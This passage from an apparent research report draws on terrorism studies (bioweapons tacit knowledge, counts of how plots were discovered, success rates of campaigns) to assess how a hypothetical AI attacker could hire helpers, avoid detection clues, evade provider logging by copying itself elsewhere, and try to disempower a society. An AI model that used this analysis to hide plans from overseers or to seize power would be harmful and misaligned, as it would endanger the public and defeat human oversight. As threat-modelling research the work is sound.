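Governments with much larger budgets have had some of the same difficulties. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that intangible factors, including how a programme organises and shares its knowledge, hold back biological weapons programmes of every size. She finds the same effects in South Africa's small programme and Aum's as in the large state programmes. Covert programmes are held back more because secrecy restricts who can learn from whom.

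Her 2014 book of the same name explains the role of tacit knowledge. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) discuss it at length in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*. A scientific paper or laboratory protocol contains only what its author could put into words. Other laboratories usually learn a procedure when someone who has used it demonstrates it in person. They then adapt it to their own conditions and rarely write down the changes. A newcomer who has every document may therefore still lack the details that made the procedure work.

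Some of this knowledge is spread across a team. In a large project, one person knows how the equipment behaves, another recognises a bad result, and each knows whom to ask. Ouagrham-Gormley draws on work on organisations by Linda Argote and Paul Ingram, who argue that these connections between people are harder to transfer than the people themselves. An employer who hires an expert from a successful programme may therefore gain less of its skill than expected.

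Michael Kenney, a political scientist, made a similar distinction for bombings and other conventional attacks in *Beyond the Internet* (2010). He separated techne, the technical knowledge that a manual can convey, from mētis, the practical judgement that people gain through experience. He argued that Islamist militants could find plenty of techne online but could not learn mētis without practice.

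The state programmes also had more ordinary failures. In Ouagrham-Gormley's account, rigid planning and secrecy led Soviet scientists to concentrate on following approved procedures, and some faked their results. The American programme suffered from divided management, repeated reorganisation and low priority. Eden mentions that frightened nuclear weapons scientists in Iraq and Libya similarly gave their dictators unrealistic estimates of progress. These are organisational limits, since people who fear a superior or want to protect a career have reasons to hide bad news.

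But according to a report that Eden cites, the Soviet Union produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria despite poor organisation. Her introduction to the roundtable also asks how far the book's argument applies to newer gene-editing tools, which make some work faster and more precise. She wants to know exactly when tacit knowledge matters. Without an answer, people can cite tacit knowledge as a reason to assume that any difficult task will stay difficult.

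An expert AI system would overcome some of these obstacles but not others. It could read the whole published literature, connect findings from different fields and keep complete records, so it might need to solve a problem only once. If one copy learned something, the others could learn it too, provided they could communicate safely. This would be an advantage over people, whose practical skills fade without use and are lost to a group when they leave.

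The AI system would first have to solve the problem, however, and perfect records of its own work would not include the undocumented adjustments that other people had made in their laboratories. It would have to rediscover them by trial and error, which takes materials and time. It would also need accurate observations. If an experiment failed because of something that no instrument measured and no assistant mentioned, expert reasoning might not identify the cause. Trials of whether AI helps novices with practical work, which a later section covers, can test part of this, but a novice with an adviser is different from an expert AI with its own laboratory.

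The obstacle is smaller when the attack takes place entirely on computers, because the system can do the work itself, see the result, and try again. This practice gives it the experience that Kenney's militants lacked.

### Hands and helpers

An AI system that used machines for physical work would have to obtain them, keep them running, and find ways to handle tasks they weren't designed for. Expertise would help it choose and operate the machines, but broken parts would still need replacing.

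Human helpers are more adaptable, but they would bring back the problems described in the Harmony documents. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, leaders try to prevent theft and betrayal by paying out money in small instalments, demanding accounts, punishing offenders, encouraging marriages within the movement, or making recruits commit a crime that prevents them from going back. Each method weakens security. For example, frequent payments leave more traces, and family ties within the movement give the police more people to follow from one arrest.

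A tireless AI planner could supervise many helpers at once, remember what each had received, and notice discrepancies in their reports. But it would still have to contact them, and it could not be sure they were telling the truth about things it could not observe. A helper who feared the consequences of failure might falsely report success, as the scientists in Iraq and Libya did. An AI system might also inspire less loyalty than a charismatic leader like Asahara, though there is no evidence from a comparable case.

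Helpers need not know what they are helping with. Bleek writes that ordinary members of Aum staffed its weapons facilities, probably often without knowing their purpose. Keeping helpers ignorant would weaken one organisational limit, because people who do not know the aim have less reason to inform on it. But they are also less able to recognise important mistakes, and they may innocently tell others about their strange job. An AI system that used helpers in this way would face the same trade-off as cell leaders who keep members ignorant of the plan.

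### Company or politics

Max Abrahms argued in *What Terrorists Really Want* (2008) that many people join a terrorist group mainly for the company of other members rather than to achieve its political aims. In his view, groups behave accordingly. They reject compromises that would meet many of their demands, change their political aims, fight rivals whose programmes are nearly the same as their own, and carry on after their original cause has become irrelevant.

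Gwern extends this argument to how groups prepare attacks. In *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, he argues that stupidity or fanaticism might explain one group's poor choices but not those of nearly all groups over a long period. He thinks members prefer plans that are exciting to discuss with friends, and that few want years of tedious training followed by permanent separation from their comrades. He also doubts there are many true fanatics, because most people value comfort and life too much to give up everything for one goal.

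Some of the inside accounts fit this. The Combating Terrorism Center reports that the Italian Red Brigades put more and more effort into attacks that appealed only to their own members and lost them outside support. In Syria's failed Islamist uprising of the late 1970s and early 1980s, foreign fighters who married local women often lost their motivation and left. Aum, which began as a yoga studio, attracted people who felt that their lives lacked purpose. Its leader then led some of them into murder, which few can have intended when they joined.

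But some groups hold back for political reasons, as the leaders who wrote to the Ramadi cell did. Competition can also make violence useful to a group even when it harms the wider cause. The Combating Terrorism Center describes how Hamas and Fatah used suicide attacks partly to gain support among Palestinians at each other's expense. That motive is political, though it has little to do with winning concessions from Israel.

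Sticking to familiar weapons can be rational too. A group knows roughly how often a familiar method works, has people who can use it, and can fix mistakes. A new method might do more harm in theory but fail for reasons that nobody in the group understands, as Aum's biological programme did. Gwern himself quotes a similar point from the intelligence firm Stratfor, that jihadists who stay within their training can do more damage than those who attempt operations beyond their skills. This argument does not explain why groups refuse good compromises, so it is a better reply to Gwern than to Abrahms.

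Both explanations can be partly true. The Combating Terrorism Center thinks commitment to the cause follows a bell curve, with few members purely ideological or purely self-interested and most in between. A leader may have political aims while his followers stay for friendship, and he may have to keep them by approving an attack that doesn't advance those aims.

The results of half-hearted groups are a poor guide to what an attacker that steadily pursued one aim could achieve. But if most groups chose sensibly, their poor results reflect real obstacles, and such an attacker would do better only where those obstacles were organisational. An AI system would not need the friendship that a cell offers, but its training might have left it with other goals or habits that kept it from pursuing one aim steadily.

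### The groups missing from the record

These case histories are few, and the same groups keep appearing in them. Bleek knows of only two non-state attempts to make and spread airborne biological weapons, Aum's and the 2001 anthrax letters to American politicians and news organisations. A study of how terrorist groups learn, summarised by the National Institute of Justice (2005), has five detailed cases, including Aum, Jemaah Islamiyah and the Provisional IRA. Nobody can estimate from so few groups how often a well-funded attempt would fail.

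The evidence also comes mostly from groups that were caught. Investigators find paperwork from groups that kept it and failed to protect it, and they interview members who are in prison or have left. This probably makes terrorists look more quarrelsome and careless than they are. Groups that fell apart before attempting anything leave little for historians to study, which biases the evidence somewhat in the other direction.

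The attacks of September 2001 show what a group could do when it was harder to reach. According to Social Science Space's *Book Review* (2015), Shapiro calls al-Qaeda, the group behind them, "the exception that proves the rule" because it could then operate in Afghanistan more securely than terrorists can now. Its members still had different aims, but its opponents were less able to exploit the communication and record-keeping it needed to manage them. An AI system might have a similar advantage for as long as its opponents could not reach or inspect the computers it ran on.

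Al-Qaeda showed poor judgement even when it had security. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Cracks in the Foundation*, another study of the Harmony documents, describes the group's leaders as autocratic, militarily incompetent, and more interested in inspiring a movement than in building an organisation that could reach military goals. They did not expect the United States to respond as fiercely as it did. A better planner might have predicted that response and waited, or chosen an attack that left its opponents less able to respond.

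## How plots are discovered

Inside accounts cover only a few groups, but several researchers have compiled longer lists of plots, including many that the police stopped, and recorded how the authorities learned of them. If most plots are discovered because somebody talks, an AI attacker made of loyal copies would be much harder to find than a human group. Its advantage would be smaller if plots are usually discovered through a theft, a purchase or some other trace.

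### Counting first clues

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) examined 86 plots against American targets from 1999 to 2009 that aimed to kill people or destroy critical infrastructure. The plotters carried out 18, not always successfully, and the authorities stopped the other 68. The first clue came from police forces, including the FBI, in 35 of those 68 plots, from members of the public in 20, and from intelligence agencies in 13.

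In 29 cases the first clue was a report of a specific plot. Twelve were tips from the public, and another 12 came from undercover agents or informants whom a plotter had unknowingly asked for help. Investigations of other crimes exposed 12 more plots. Half of those investigations involved crimes that often accompany terrorism, such as robbery and counterfeiting, and the rest involved routine matters such as traffic stops and parole violations. Only one plot came to light because somebody reported a person apparently scouting a target. Strom and colleagues could not explain why stockpiles of weapons or materials were never the first clue, although police often found them in later searches.

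*Terrorist Plots Against the United States* (Strom, Hollywood and Pope, 2016) extends the list to 150 plots between 1995 and 2012. Al-Qaeda and its allies were behind almost 40 percent of them, and white supremacist and anti-government plotters together were behind about another 40 percent. The authorities stopped plots more successfully after September 2001 than in the six years before.

*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) lists 176 unsuccessful plots against Americans at home and abroad between 1987 and October 2010. Fifteen failed in the attempt, the plotters called off nine, and for 24 the reason was unknown or disputed. Outsiders thwarted the remaining 128, of which 89 were domestic. Informants, undercover agents or public tips, which Dahl groups together as human intelligence, played a part in 66 of the 89 domestic cases, or 74 percent. Intercepted calls or internet traffic helped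 in 11, and chance encounters with the police in eight. Some plots could count in more than one category. Abroad, by contrast, operations by foreign or American intelligence and security forces played a part in 22 of 39 cases, and human intelligence in 14.

Dahl's grouping combines betrayals by members with tips from strangers who notice something odd. In 2006, men planning to attack the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey took a video of their training to a shop to have it copied onto a DVD. An employee saw them in the video firing what he thought were automatic rifles and called the police. The FBI then placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months. The informants supplied much of the evidence, but they were there only because the plotters had let a stranger see the video.

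START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) covers 121 plots from 1993 to 2017, 82 percent of which were foiled at least in part. It gives one main reason each of these was foiled: surveillance (36 percent), informants (29 percent), tips from the community or family (17 percent), officers who intervened on the spot (13 percent), and separate investigations (4 percent). The share for surveillance is higher than Dahl's figure for interception partly because surveillance is a broader category, which may include cases in which a tip told the police whom to watch.

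Financial traces may have mattered in some of the investigations, but none of these three counts has a category for them.

The newest count is *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), from the extremism research institute ISD. It lists 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots in 2025, so the authorities stopped 47 percent of the known cases, compared with 79 percent in Strom's first study. The two figures are not directly comparable because ISD also includes violence motivated by personal grievance. For jihadists alone, CSIS's *Jihadist Terrorism in the United States* counts 27 attacks and 46 disrupted plots from 2013 to 2019, and eight attacks and ten disrupted plots from 2020 to New Year's Day 2025. These totals don't show what alerted the authorities, so shares by type of clue have to come from the older studies.

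### Attackers with no accomplices

Lone attackers partly show what happens when a plot has no accomplices who could betray it. A 2014 study by Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert covered 119 of them. In 64 percent of cases, family or friends knew that the person specifically intended to take part in terrorism, and in 58 percent, other people knew details of the preparations. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2017) examined 55 lone actors and found that they were generally bad at operational security, usually giving away their motives or capabilities months or even years before the attack.

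Disagreement within a group cannot explain why lone attackers leak their plans. They seem to do so because they live among other people and talk to them. An AI system might have no family and no wish for sympathy, but it could still reveal a plot. A later section covers the incidents of 2026, which bear on whether AI agents keep one another's secrets.

Lone attackers leak their plans, but their plots still get further than those of groups. In Strom's first study, nearly 30 percent of plots by individuals reached execution, compared with 16 percent of plots by groups. Of the plots START classed as the work of true or possible lone wolves, 63 percent had at least some success, compared with about 21 percent of all the plots.

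START's figure overstates the advantage of acting alone, however, because its definition of a true lone wolf excludes anyone who met people he took to be fellow believers. Someone who confided in an undercover agent would not count, which removes many of the lone plotters whom the police caught. START also found that bombings were more often foiled and armed assaults more often successful, so if people acting alone tend to choose guns, that may explain part of their success.

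Some attackers succeed even after leaking their plans, because a leak does not always lead to discovery. Strom and colleagues found that clues had surfaced earlier in seven of the 18 plots that reached execution. The father of the man who tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 had told American officials about his son's extremist views and possible travel to Yemen. The officials opened a file on the son but did not add him to the terrorist screening database.

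Lone attackers give up a group's labour and range of skills in exchange for independence, and Schuurman and colleagues found that most are not highly lethal. An AI system running many copies might avoid this trade-off because it could have a group's capacity without human accomplices, though the human record contains no attacker of this kind.

### Talkers and traces

The last column of the table groups the clues to Strom's 68 plots by whether they depended on somebody talking or only on an observable trace. Talking includes both insiders informing on a plot and plotters giving themselves away. This grouping is the report author's interpretation, not Strom and colleagues' own.

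| First clue | Plots | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Public tip about a specific plot | 12 | Talk |
| Request for help to an undercover agent or informant | 12 | Talk |
| Recruiting or volunteering online | 3 | Talk |
| Threat sent to the target | 2 | Talk |
| Extremist rants | 2 | Talk |
| Crimes that often accompany terrorism | 6 | Trace |
| Unrelated crimes | 6 | Trace |
| Other suspicious activity or documents | 8 | Trace |
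| Links to known suspects, or earlier non-violent attacks | 17 | Unclear |

Talk exposed 31 plots (46 percent) and traces exposed 20 (29 percent). The other 17 were discovered through links to known suspects. They are hard to classify because the police might learn of such a link by watching a meeting (a trace) or by questioning a prisoner (talk). The share for talk could therefore be from 46 to 71 percent. Some of the public tips may also have come from strangers who saw a trace, which would lower the share for talk. In START's data, informants and tips together account for 46 percent. That matches the lower figure, perhaps by coincidence, since the two studies cover different plots and code them differently.

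Almost half of the 31 plots in the first group were discovered because the plotters went looking for help. In twelve plots they approached an agent or informant, and in three they looked for people online. They were caught because they could not tell whom to trust, before anyone who shared their secret had betrayed them.

### Plots that distort the shares

Some of those approaches to informants may have been stings that created the plots they stopped. START describes 12 plots that the authorities knew about from the first expression of intent but stopped only at the final stage. In most, undercover officers supplied fake weapons and waited for the suspect to use or collect them. Some of these suspects might never have found a real weapon or accomplice. If all 12 approaches to agents and informants in Strom's data were stings like these, excluding them would lower the share of plots discovered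 through talk from 46 to 34 percent, slightly below the 36 percent discovered through traces.

Cases counted as foiled plots do not always involve a planned attack. Dahl includes six men from Lackawanna, New York, who had attended an al-Qaeda training camp. They had kept a low profile since September 2001 and were not planning an attack when the FBI arrested them.

It can also be hard to tell whether an informant began an investigation or joined it later. New America, a Washington think tank, could not determine what started the investigations of 62 people. An informant took part in 23 of those cases, but something else may have alerted the police first. Counting every informant as a leak would exaggerate the importance of insiders.

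Secrecy probably biases the shares in the same direction. Intelligence agencies seldom reveal plots they discover by intercepting messages, because this could expose their methods. Adding 11 such secret cases to the regrouped data would make traces as common as talk. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that their public sources probably understate the role of intelligence.

The data leave out undetected plots. Dahl remarks that we rarely hear about plots that the plotters themselves called off, and plotters who told nobody are also less likely to appear in the data unless they attacked. The 46 percent is therefore a share of discovered plots, and does not mean that a silent attacker would be 46 percent more likely to escape.

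### What would still give an AI attacker away

An AI attacker that used no human helpers would avoid leaving most of the clues that come from plotters talking to other people. It would have no reason to approach an undercover agent for help, and no relatives to report it. It would still have to announce itself if its aim was coercion, but not if it was disempowerment.

An AI attacker would also avoid some of the traces that expose human plotters. Police found six of the plots in Strom's study through unrelated crimes, but an AI system would not commit offences such as breaking parole or running a red light. In 1995, plotters planning to blow up a dozen airliners over the Pacific gave themselves away by starting a fire in their Manila flat. An AI system would not have this kind of accident because it has no body or home. It would be more likely to leave traces through crimes that support an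 attack, because victims could report the theft of money, accounts or computing time.

Intercepted messages can also expose a group whose members are all loyal. Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009, had exchanged e-mails with an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan. British intelligence reportedly found the connection by intercepting another man's messages to the same contact. The formal models suggest that copies of an AI that communicated with one another would run a similar risk.

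But traces are harder to interpret than tips. Dahl argues that the authorities usually stop plots because they have precise information about what particular people are planning, and rarely because an analyst pieces together scattered clues. In Strom's data, links to other investigations or intelligence files triggered the full investigation in only three of the 68 cases. If no one involved in an attack might talk, the authorities would have to rely more on traces, which have a weaker public record of exposing plots.

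Investigators would also have to deal with false alarms. According to Cato Unbound's *An Exaggerated Threat* (2012), the FBI opened more than 82,000 assessments of possible terrorist activity in the two years to March 2011. Strom's first study found about eight plots a year. If that rate held, the FBI was opening roughly 5,000 assessments for every plot that became public. Someone who names the plotters can save investigators much of this work, but a burst of unusual network traffic may have many innocent explanations.

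However, an AI attacker would leave some traces that human groups do not. If it ran on a company's servers, the company could record its inputs and outputs, including instructions passed between copies. These records would show its planning more directly than police have ever been able to observe a human suspect's. They would help only if someone examined them and could recognise an attack, and the company could no longer record any copy that moved to other machines.

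Running many copies of the AI elsewhere would still take processors, electricity and network capacity. Someone would have to pay for these or steal them without the owner noticing. A sudden large demand for computing is a clue, but like other traces it is weak on its own, because the customer might be a legitimate business. It would be most useful when combined with more specific evidence, such as a stolen payment account.

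A captured copy could reveal much more, perhaps the whole plan, but the attacker's opponents would first have to find it and be able to read it. Humans planned all the plots in these counts, so we cannot tell from the data how often provider records, computing use or captured copies would expose an AI attacker in time.

Human plots often develop slowly, which gives the authorities time to discover them. Of the 114 plots for which START knew the stage of discovery, the authorities learned of 61 when the plotters were first expressing their intent and 30 only during the attack. An AI system might move from intention to cyberattack much faster, leaving less time for discovery. A physical attack would still require it to wait for equipment and materials.

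An AI attacker without disloyal members could still benefit from careless or poorly coordinated human defenders. While the FBI was following Zazi, New York police officers asked an imam about him without telling the agents. The imam alerted Zazi, and the FBI had to hurry its arrests.

### Hiring people

An AI system that needed people for physical work would create many of the clues it could otherwise avoid. It would have to approach candidates without knowing which of them were informants, and approaching an informant exposed 12 of the plots Strom studied. It might check candidates' backgrounds more thoroughly than a terrorist could, but undercover agents have false backgrounds designed to pass such checks. Confirming that someone is reliable is difficult even for the FBI, which placed a second informant in the Fort Dix group partly to check on the first.

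Helpers who did not know the plan could still expose it by talking about a strange task they were given. The shop employee in the Fort Dix case knew nothing of the plot and was unsure what to make of the video. He discussed it with his family that night and told his managers and the police the next day.

A hired helper would also have less reason than a believer to keep quiet. Most of the lone attackers in the 2014 study let somebody learn of their intentions, even though they were hiding their own crimes. Dividing the work among more helpers would leave each with less to tell, but every additional person adds another chance of exposure, as in Grimes's leak model. Helpers also have cars, phones and bank accounts, so police could find them through a traffic stop or an unrelated investigation.

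Catching a helper might not lead police to an AI attacker. A recruit to a human terrorist group has often met other members and can name or describe them. Someone hired by an AI system might have only messages and payment records to hand over, and might not know that his employer was a machine. Police could stop his part of the plan at once, but to find the AI system they would have to trace those records to the computers it was using.

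## Whether campaigns achieve their aims

Plotters who evade the police can kill many people and still achieve none of their aims. Several researchers have measured how often armed groups succeed by comparing the groups' demands with what governments later did. Success is rare by almost every count, but why groups fail matters more here than how often they fail. A stronger attacker might succeed if groups fail because they are small and weak, but greater strength might help much less if they fail because violence makes governments and voters refuse to give in.

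### Counting successes

In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Abrahms studied the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. He used standard reference works to identify their 42 political aims. He graded each outcome as a total, partial or limited success, or as no success, and counted the first two grades as successes. He was generous in crediting terrorism with every success, even where a peace process might have contributed, and in not penalising groups whose attacks provoked a damaging response.

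The groups fully achieved only three of their 42 aims (7 percent). The Lebanese Shia group Hezbollah drove out international peacekeepers in 1984 and Israeli forces in 2000, and the Tamil Tigers controlled parts of Sri Lanka's coast from 1990. Counting limited successes raises the share to 17 percent. Abrahms cites a study that found economic sanctions, which most experts consider a weak tool, succeeded 34 percent of the time.

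He concluded that a group's choice of targets explained the outcomes better than its aims did. All three successes went to groups that mostly attacked military and diplomatic targets rather than civilians. The table shows how many of his 42 cases succeeded, by aim and main target.

| Aim | Mostly military targets | Mostly civilian targets |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | 3 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Transforming or destroying a state or society | 0 of 7 | 0 of 18 |
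| Other | 0 of 2 | 0 of 7 |
| All aims | 3 of 14 | 0 of 28 |

The only aims that any group on the list achieved were territorial, and groups that mostly attacked civilians seldom had such aims. A fair test of targeting would compare groups with similar aims, but only eight cases involve territory. All three successes went to groups that mostly attacked military targets, which would happen by chance about 18 percent of the time if targeting made no difference. Hezbollah also accounts for two of the three. So the 2006 figures show that success was rare, but they are weak evidence that attacking civilians caused the failures.

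Abrahms's view has stronger support from a larger study. *The Political Effectiveness of Terrorism Revisited* (Abrahms, 2012) compared 125 violent campaigns and found that those against civilian targets were significantly less effective. According to *The effectiveness of terrorism*, a research review, civilian targeting remained the best explanation for failure even after Abrahms accounted for each side's fighting capacity and the scale of the group's aims.

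The political scientist Page Fortna made a similar comparison within civil wars, between rebels who used terrorism and rebels who did not. In her early results from 2011, as reported in a 2014 essay published by E-International Relations, no rebel group that used terrorism won its war, and such groups were less likely to reach a peace agreement. In her 2015 study, terrorism made civil wars last longer, and she suggests that it may help a group survive at the cost of its political aims. However, some of the difference could arise because rebels turn to terrorism when they are already too weak to fight an army and would have done badly anyway.

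Seth Jones and Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation studied how terrorist groups end. Of the groups that had ended since 1968, 43 percent joined the political process, the police broke up about 40 percent, and 10 percent won. The share of winners falls to about 4 percent if groups that were still active are counted as failures, though some of those might yet win. Jones and Libicki also judged that terrorism usually had little or nothing to do with the victories.

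Jones and Libicki's count is a useful check on Abrahms's first study. All the groups on the State Department's list were still active in 2001 or later, so the list leaves out any that had already won and disbanded or had collapsed. Jones and Libicki included groups that had ended and still found a low success rate.

### Why the counts differ

Robert Pape reached the opposite conclusion about suicide attacks. In a 2003 article, he linked six of 11 campaigns to significant policy changes by the target state, and in a 2005 book, he linked seven of 13. The book left out ongoing campaigns, although they had already lasted longer on average than the finished ones. According to a calculation cited by E-International Relations, counting the ongoing campaigns as failures would reduce the success rate to 24 percent.

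The two sides also disagree about what counts as a victory. Pape counted Israel's partial withdrawals from Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two successes for Palestinian groups, and its release of the Hamas leader Sheikh Ahmed Yassin in 1997 as another. Abrahms calls these tactical gains, because the number of Israeli settlers grew greatly over the same period and Israel went on imprisoning and killing militants. He adds that ten of the 11 campaigns in Pape's article were against just three countries (Israel, Sri Lanka and Turkey), and that the groups in the article that won real victories mostly attacked military targets.

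Pape asked whether violence had moved a government at all, while Abrahms asked whether groups had got what they said they wanted, a stricter standard by which terrorism usually fails. Peter Krause, another political scientist, argues that most of the disagreement disappears once everyone applies the same standard to comparable cases.

But the stricter standard can miss gains that fall short of a group's main goal. Abrahms recorded no success for ETA, the Basque separatist group, because it did not win a state, yet he mentions that it made some progress on civil and political rights. Some Basques may have cared more about those rights than about independence. Abrahms replies that terrorists generally want the same things as their supporters and differ only in believing that violence will achieve them. If so, concessions that fall well short of a group's demands should disappoint its supporters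 too, but that is unlikely to be true of every group.

Others object that terrorists fail simply because they are weak. Abrahms answers that this concedes his point, since it means such groups are unlikely to force a change of policy. His answer is reasonable if the question is whether terrorism works for the groups that use it. For an attacker with much greater means, we need to know how weakness causes failure, and whether something else would make even a strong attacker fail. Three possible explanations for failure are publicity, follow-up and backlash.

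### What publicity achieves

Abrahms notes that few researchers dispute that terrorism often wins attention and support. He left this out of his count because he was measuring terrorism's effect on the country under attack. In 1969, within months of a Palestinian group hijacking an American airliner, the United Nations General Assembly recognised the "inalienable rights" of the Palestinian people. Palestinian gunmen killed 11 members of Israel's Olympic team in Munich in 1972, and the Assembly later invited Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, to address it. The historian Bruce Hoffman doubts that this would have happened without international terrorism.

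The attacks may not have caused the recognition that followed them, since the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 had also drawn attention to the Palestinians. Even if they did, attention was not enough to achieve the aims of the Palestinian groups in Abrahms's study, such as destroying Israel or establishing a state in all of historic Palestine. None of the groups had more than limited success.

Publicity also helps a group compete with its rivals. A 2013 study cited by E-International Relations found that violence is more common where there is more political competition. David Jaeger and colleagues studied how Palestinians' support for factions shifted after attacks. According to *The effectiveness of terrorism*, they found that violence by Fatah, the largest secular faction, reduced support for smaller secular groups, while violence by Hamas reduced support for smaller Islamist ones. Few people moved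 between the secular and Islamist camps. The attacks seem to have attracted mainly people who already shared the group's general outlook.

Only an attacker that needs followers benefits from this kind of publicity. A small group may have to keep attacking to keep a rival from taking its recruits and donations, while an attacker without human members could stay silent when attention would be dangerous.

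Publicity is less useful for communicating demands. Abrahms argues that people notice the deaths and the fear but take little interest in what the attacker wants. Groups sometimes make this worse by changing their demands or not claiming responsibility. People may not believe even a prompt statement about who was responsible. After jihadists bombed trains in Madrid in March 2004, killing 191 people, the Spanish government kept blaming ETA even though ETA denied responsibility.

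An attacker with more resources could state one demand clearly and repeat it. It could also prove it was responsible, perhaps by revealing something only the attacker would know. But greater resources would not determine how the people under attack interpreted the violence, or whether they believed that meeting the demand would end it.

### Turning an attack into control

Attention to an attack fades, and a government that has survived one can wait to see whether there will be another. Larger groups are more likely to achieve gains and tend to last longer, which *The effectiveness of terrorism* describes as one of the field's most consistent findings. They can replace their losses and continue an expensive campaign. All three successes in Abrahms's first study came from groups that fought armies for years and had territory to operate from.

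Controlling territory does not secure a victory as long as the other side keeps its army. The Tamil Tigers ran part of Sri Lanka for years, with their own courts and police force, and Abrahms recorded them as a partial success in 2006. Government forces destroyed the Tigers in 2009.

Rivalry within a movement can also waste its strength. Krause argues that movements gain more when a single group dominates, because it can follow one strategy, make more credible threats and avoid fighting its allies. A peace deal can make this largely organisational weakness worse for the groups that refuse to sign, because former militants may then help the government find them. An attacker made of loyal copies of one AI would have neither problem, though it could still lose because its opponents had more weapons, machines or money.

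Violence may bring short-term gains even when it does not bring victory. Jakana Thomas (2014) found that rebels in civil wars who attacked civilians more often were more likely to be invited to peace talks and gained more concessions in the following months. Her results could be consistent with Fortna's despite the apparent conflict, because a government might talk to a group to get a pause in the violence and still refuse its main demand. Audrey Kurth Cronin found that fewer than 18 percent of the 457 terrorist groups she studied ever negotiated. Only about a third of talks produced an agreement, so roughly 6 percent of groups would have reached one if those rates applied evenly.

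The end of British rule in Palestine shows what a successful campaign of attrition needs. Hoffman's study of the case, summarised in *The effectiveness of terrorism*, describes a government that was losing interest in staying. The Second World War had weakened Britain's economy, and the United States was pressing Britain to leave. British forces used torture and other violence but could not keep up enough repression to destroy the Jewish armed groups. The British public was also increasingly sensitive to losses, such as the bombing of the King David Hotel in Jerusalem and the hanging of two British sergeants.

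Whether this was a victory for terrorism is disputed. *Terrorism Success Stories Revisited*, a book chapter on the best-known victories, argues that the Irgun, one of those Jewish groups, succeeded because it attacked military and other government targets, and it explains the successes of the African National Congress and Hezbollah the same way. On either view, the attackers made staying worse for Britain than leaving. They did not have to defeat Britain itself, and the British could go home to an intact country.

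The peacekeepers and Israelis in Lebanon could also withdraw. Sri Lanka had more to lose, but its government kept the capital and its armed forces. No attacker in these studies could disempower a state outright, so the campaigns' failure rates do not show how often an attacker with that ability would fail. Armed movements have occasionally taken over a country, as the Taliban did in Afghanistan in 2021, but they did so with an army that could occupy its cities.

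Preventing something takes less strength than controlling it. Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter found that parties to peace negotiations in civil wars reached an agreement in about six out of ten cases without terrorist violence, but in only one out of four with it. In 1995 a single gunman, Yigal Amir, seriously harmed the Israeli-Palestinian peace process by killing Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin. Such attackers don't need to control anything afterwards, because they succeed if mistrust stops other people from cooperating.

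An attacker that wanted to disempower a society could exploit that fragility at first, but it would then have to stop people from repairing the damage. It could keep up the attack for longer if it had more resources, but its opponents would also recover faster if they had more resources and could still coordinate. Perfectly loyal members would help the attacker sustain the attack much more than they would help it slow the recovery.

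### How targets interpret attacks on civilians

Abrahms's explanation for the failure of terrorism starts from a theory in social psychology. In the 1960s Edward Jones and others found that observers tend to assume a person intended the effects of their actions. For example, a boy who sees his mother close a door and notices that the room is quieter concludes that she wanted quiet.

Abrahms applies this to terrorism. An attack on civilians kills innocent people, spreads fear, damages the economy and leads to restrictions on liberty. The public sees these effects and concludes that the attackers want to destroy its society, even if they have asked only for territory. Concessions then look useless, because the public doesn't expect attackers with that aim to stop once they receive territory. Attacks on soldiers are less likely to give this impression, since they fit a limited aim such as ending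 an occupation.

Psychologists have confirmed the general tendency in dozens of laboratory experiments, but Abrahms noted in 2006 that few researchers had applied it to international relations. His best evidence comes from Russian opinion polls. In the first Chechen war, from 1994 to 1996, Chechen fighters mostly attacked Russian forces in Chechnya. About 70 percent of Russians opposed the war and, by two to one, Russians preferred an independent Chechnya to continued fighting. In August 1996 the Russian government signed an agreement that gave Chechnya independence in practice.

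In September 1999 three bombs in Russian apartment buildings killed 229 people. The authorities blamed Chechens, although nobody has definitively established who was responsible. Afterward, only 15 percent of Russians thought the Chechens were fighting for independence, and almost twice as many named a motive such as killing Russians or bringing chaos to the country. Russians had favored Chechen independence by two to one before the bombings, but they now favored war by the same margin, even when pollsters mentioned heavy Russian losses. Six months after the bombings, 73 percent wanted federal forces to advance into Chechnya and 19 percent wanted peace talks.

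The change was large, but the bombs may not have caused all of it. Three years had passed since the first war, and foreign jihadists had begun to use Chechnya as a refuge. Vladimir Putin, who became president soon afterwards, said "terrorists" where others had said "Chechens", and called the second war a campaign against terrorism. Some Russians may have taken their view of Chechen aims from him.

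Distrust is a simpler explanation that also fits the polls. In 2002, 71 percent of Russians still supported the idea of exchanging land for peace, but they did not trust the Chechens to keep their side of the bargain, and the reason they gave most often was the terrorist attacks. Fortna similarly suggests that governments trust terrorists less than other rebels. People who think an enemy has limited aims but breaks its promises have as little reason to make concessions as people who think it wants to destroy them. Abrahms's theory and the distrust theory therefore both predict that people will refuse concessions, and the Russian data do not clearly distinguish between them.

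Khusrav Gaibulloev and Todd Sandler found that hostage-takers were less likely to get what they wanted if they harmed their captives. Hostage-takers usually ask for something limited, such as money or the release of prisoners, so harming people seems to reduce concessions even when the demand is limited. But kidnappers also can't trade a hostage they have killed, so the result only partly supports Abrahms.

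Both explanations concern what the people under attack believe, and neither requires the attacker to be weak. A more powerful attacker might be distrusted more, because it could more easily break its promises. But it could avoid some of the reaction by attacking only military or government targets, or by hiding its responsibility. After the apartment bombings, the Russian public turned on the suspected attackers without proof, which suggests that anonymity gives limited protection.

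There is some evidence that strong attackers provoke the same reaction. Jaeger and colleagues found that Israeli violence moved Palestinians towards more hardline political groups, although Israel was by far the stronger side. More moderate attitudes returned within three months. A reaction this brief might not stop an attacker that could wait before striking again, but each new attack could renew the reaction.

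### How strongly the public reacts

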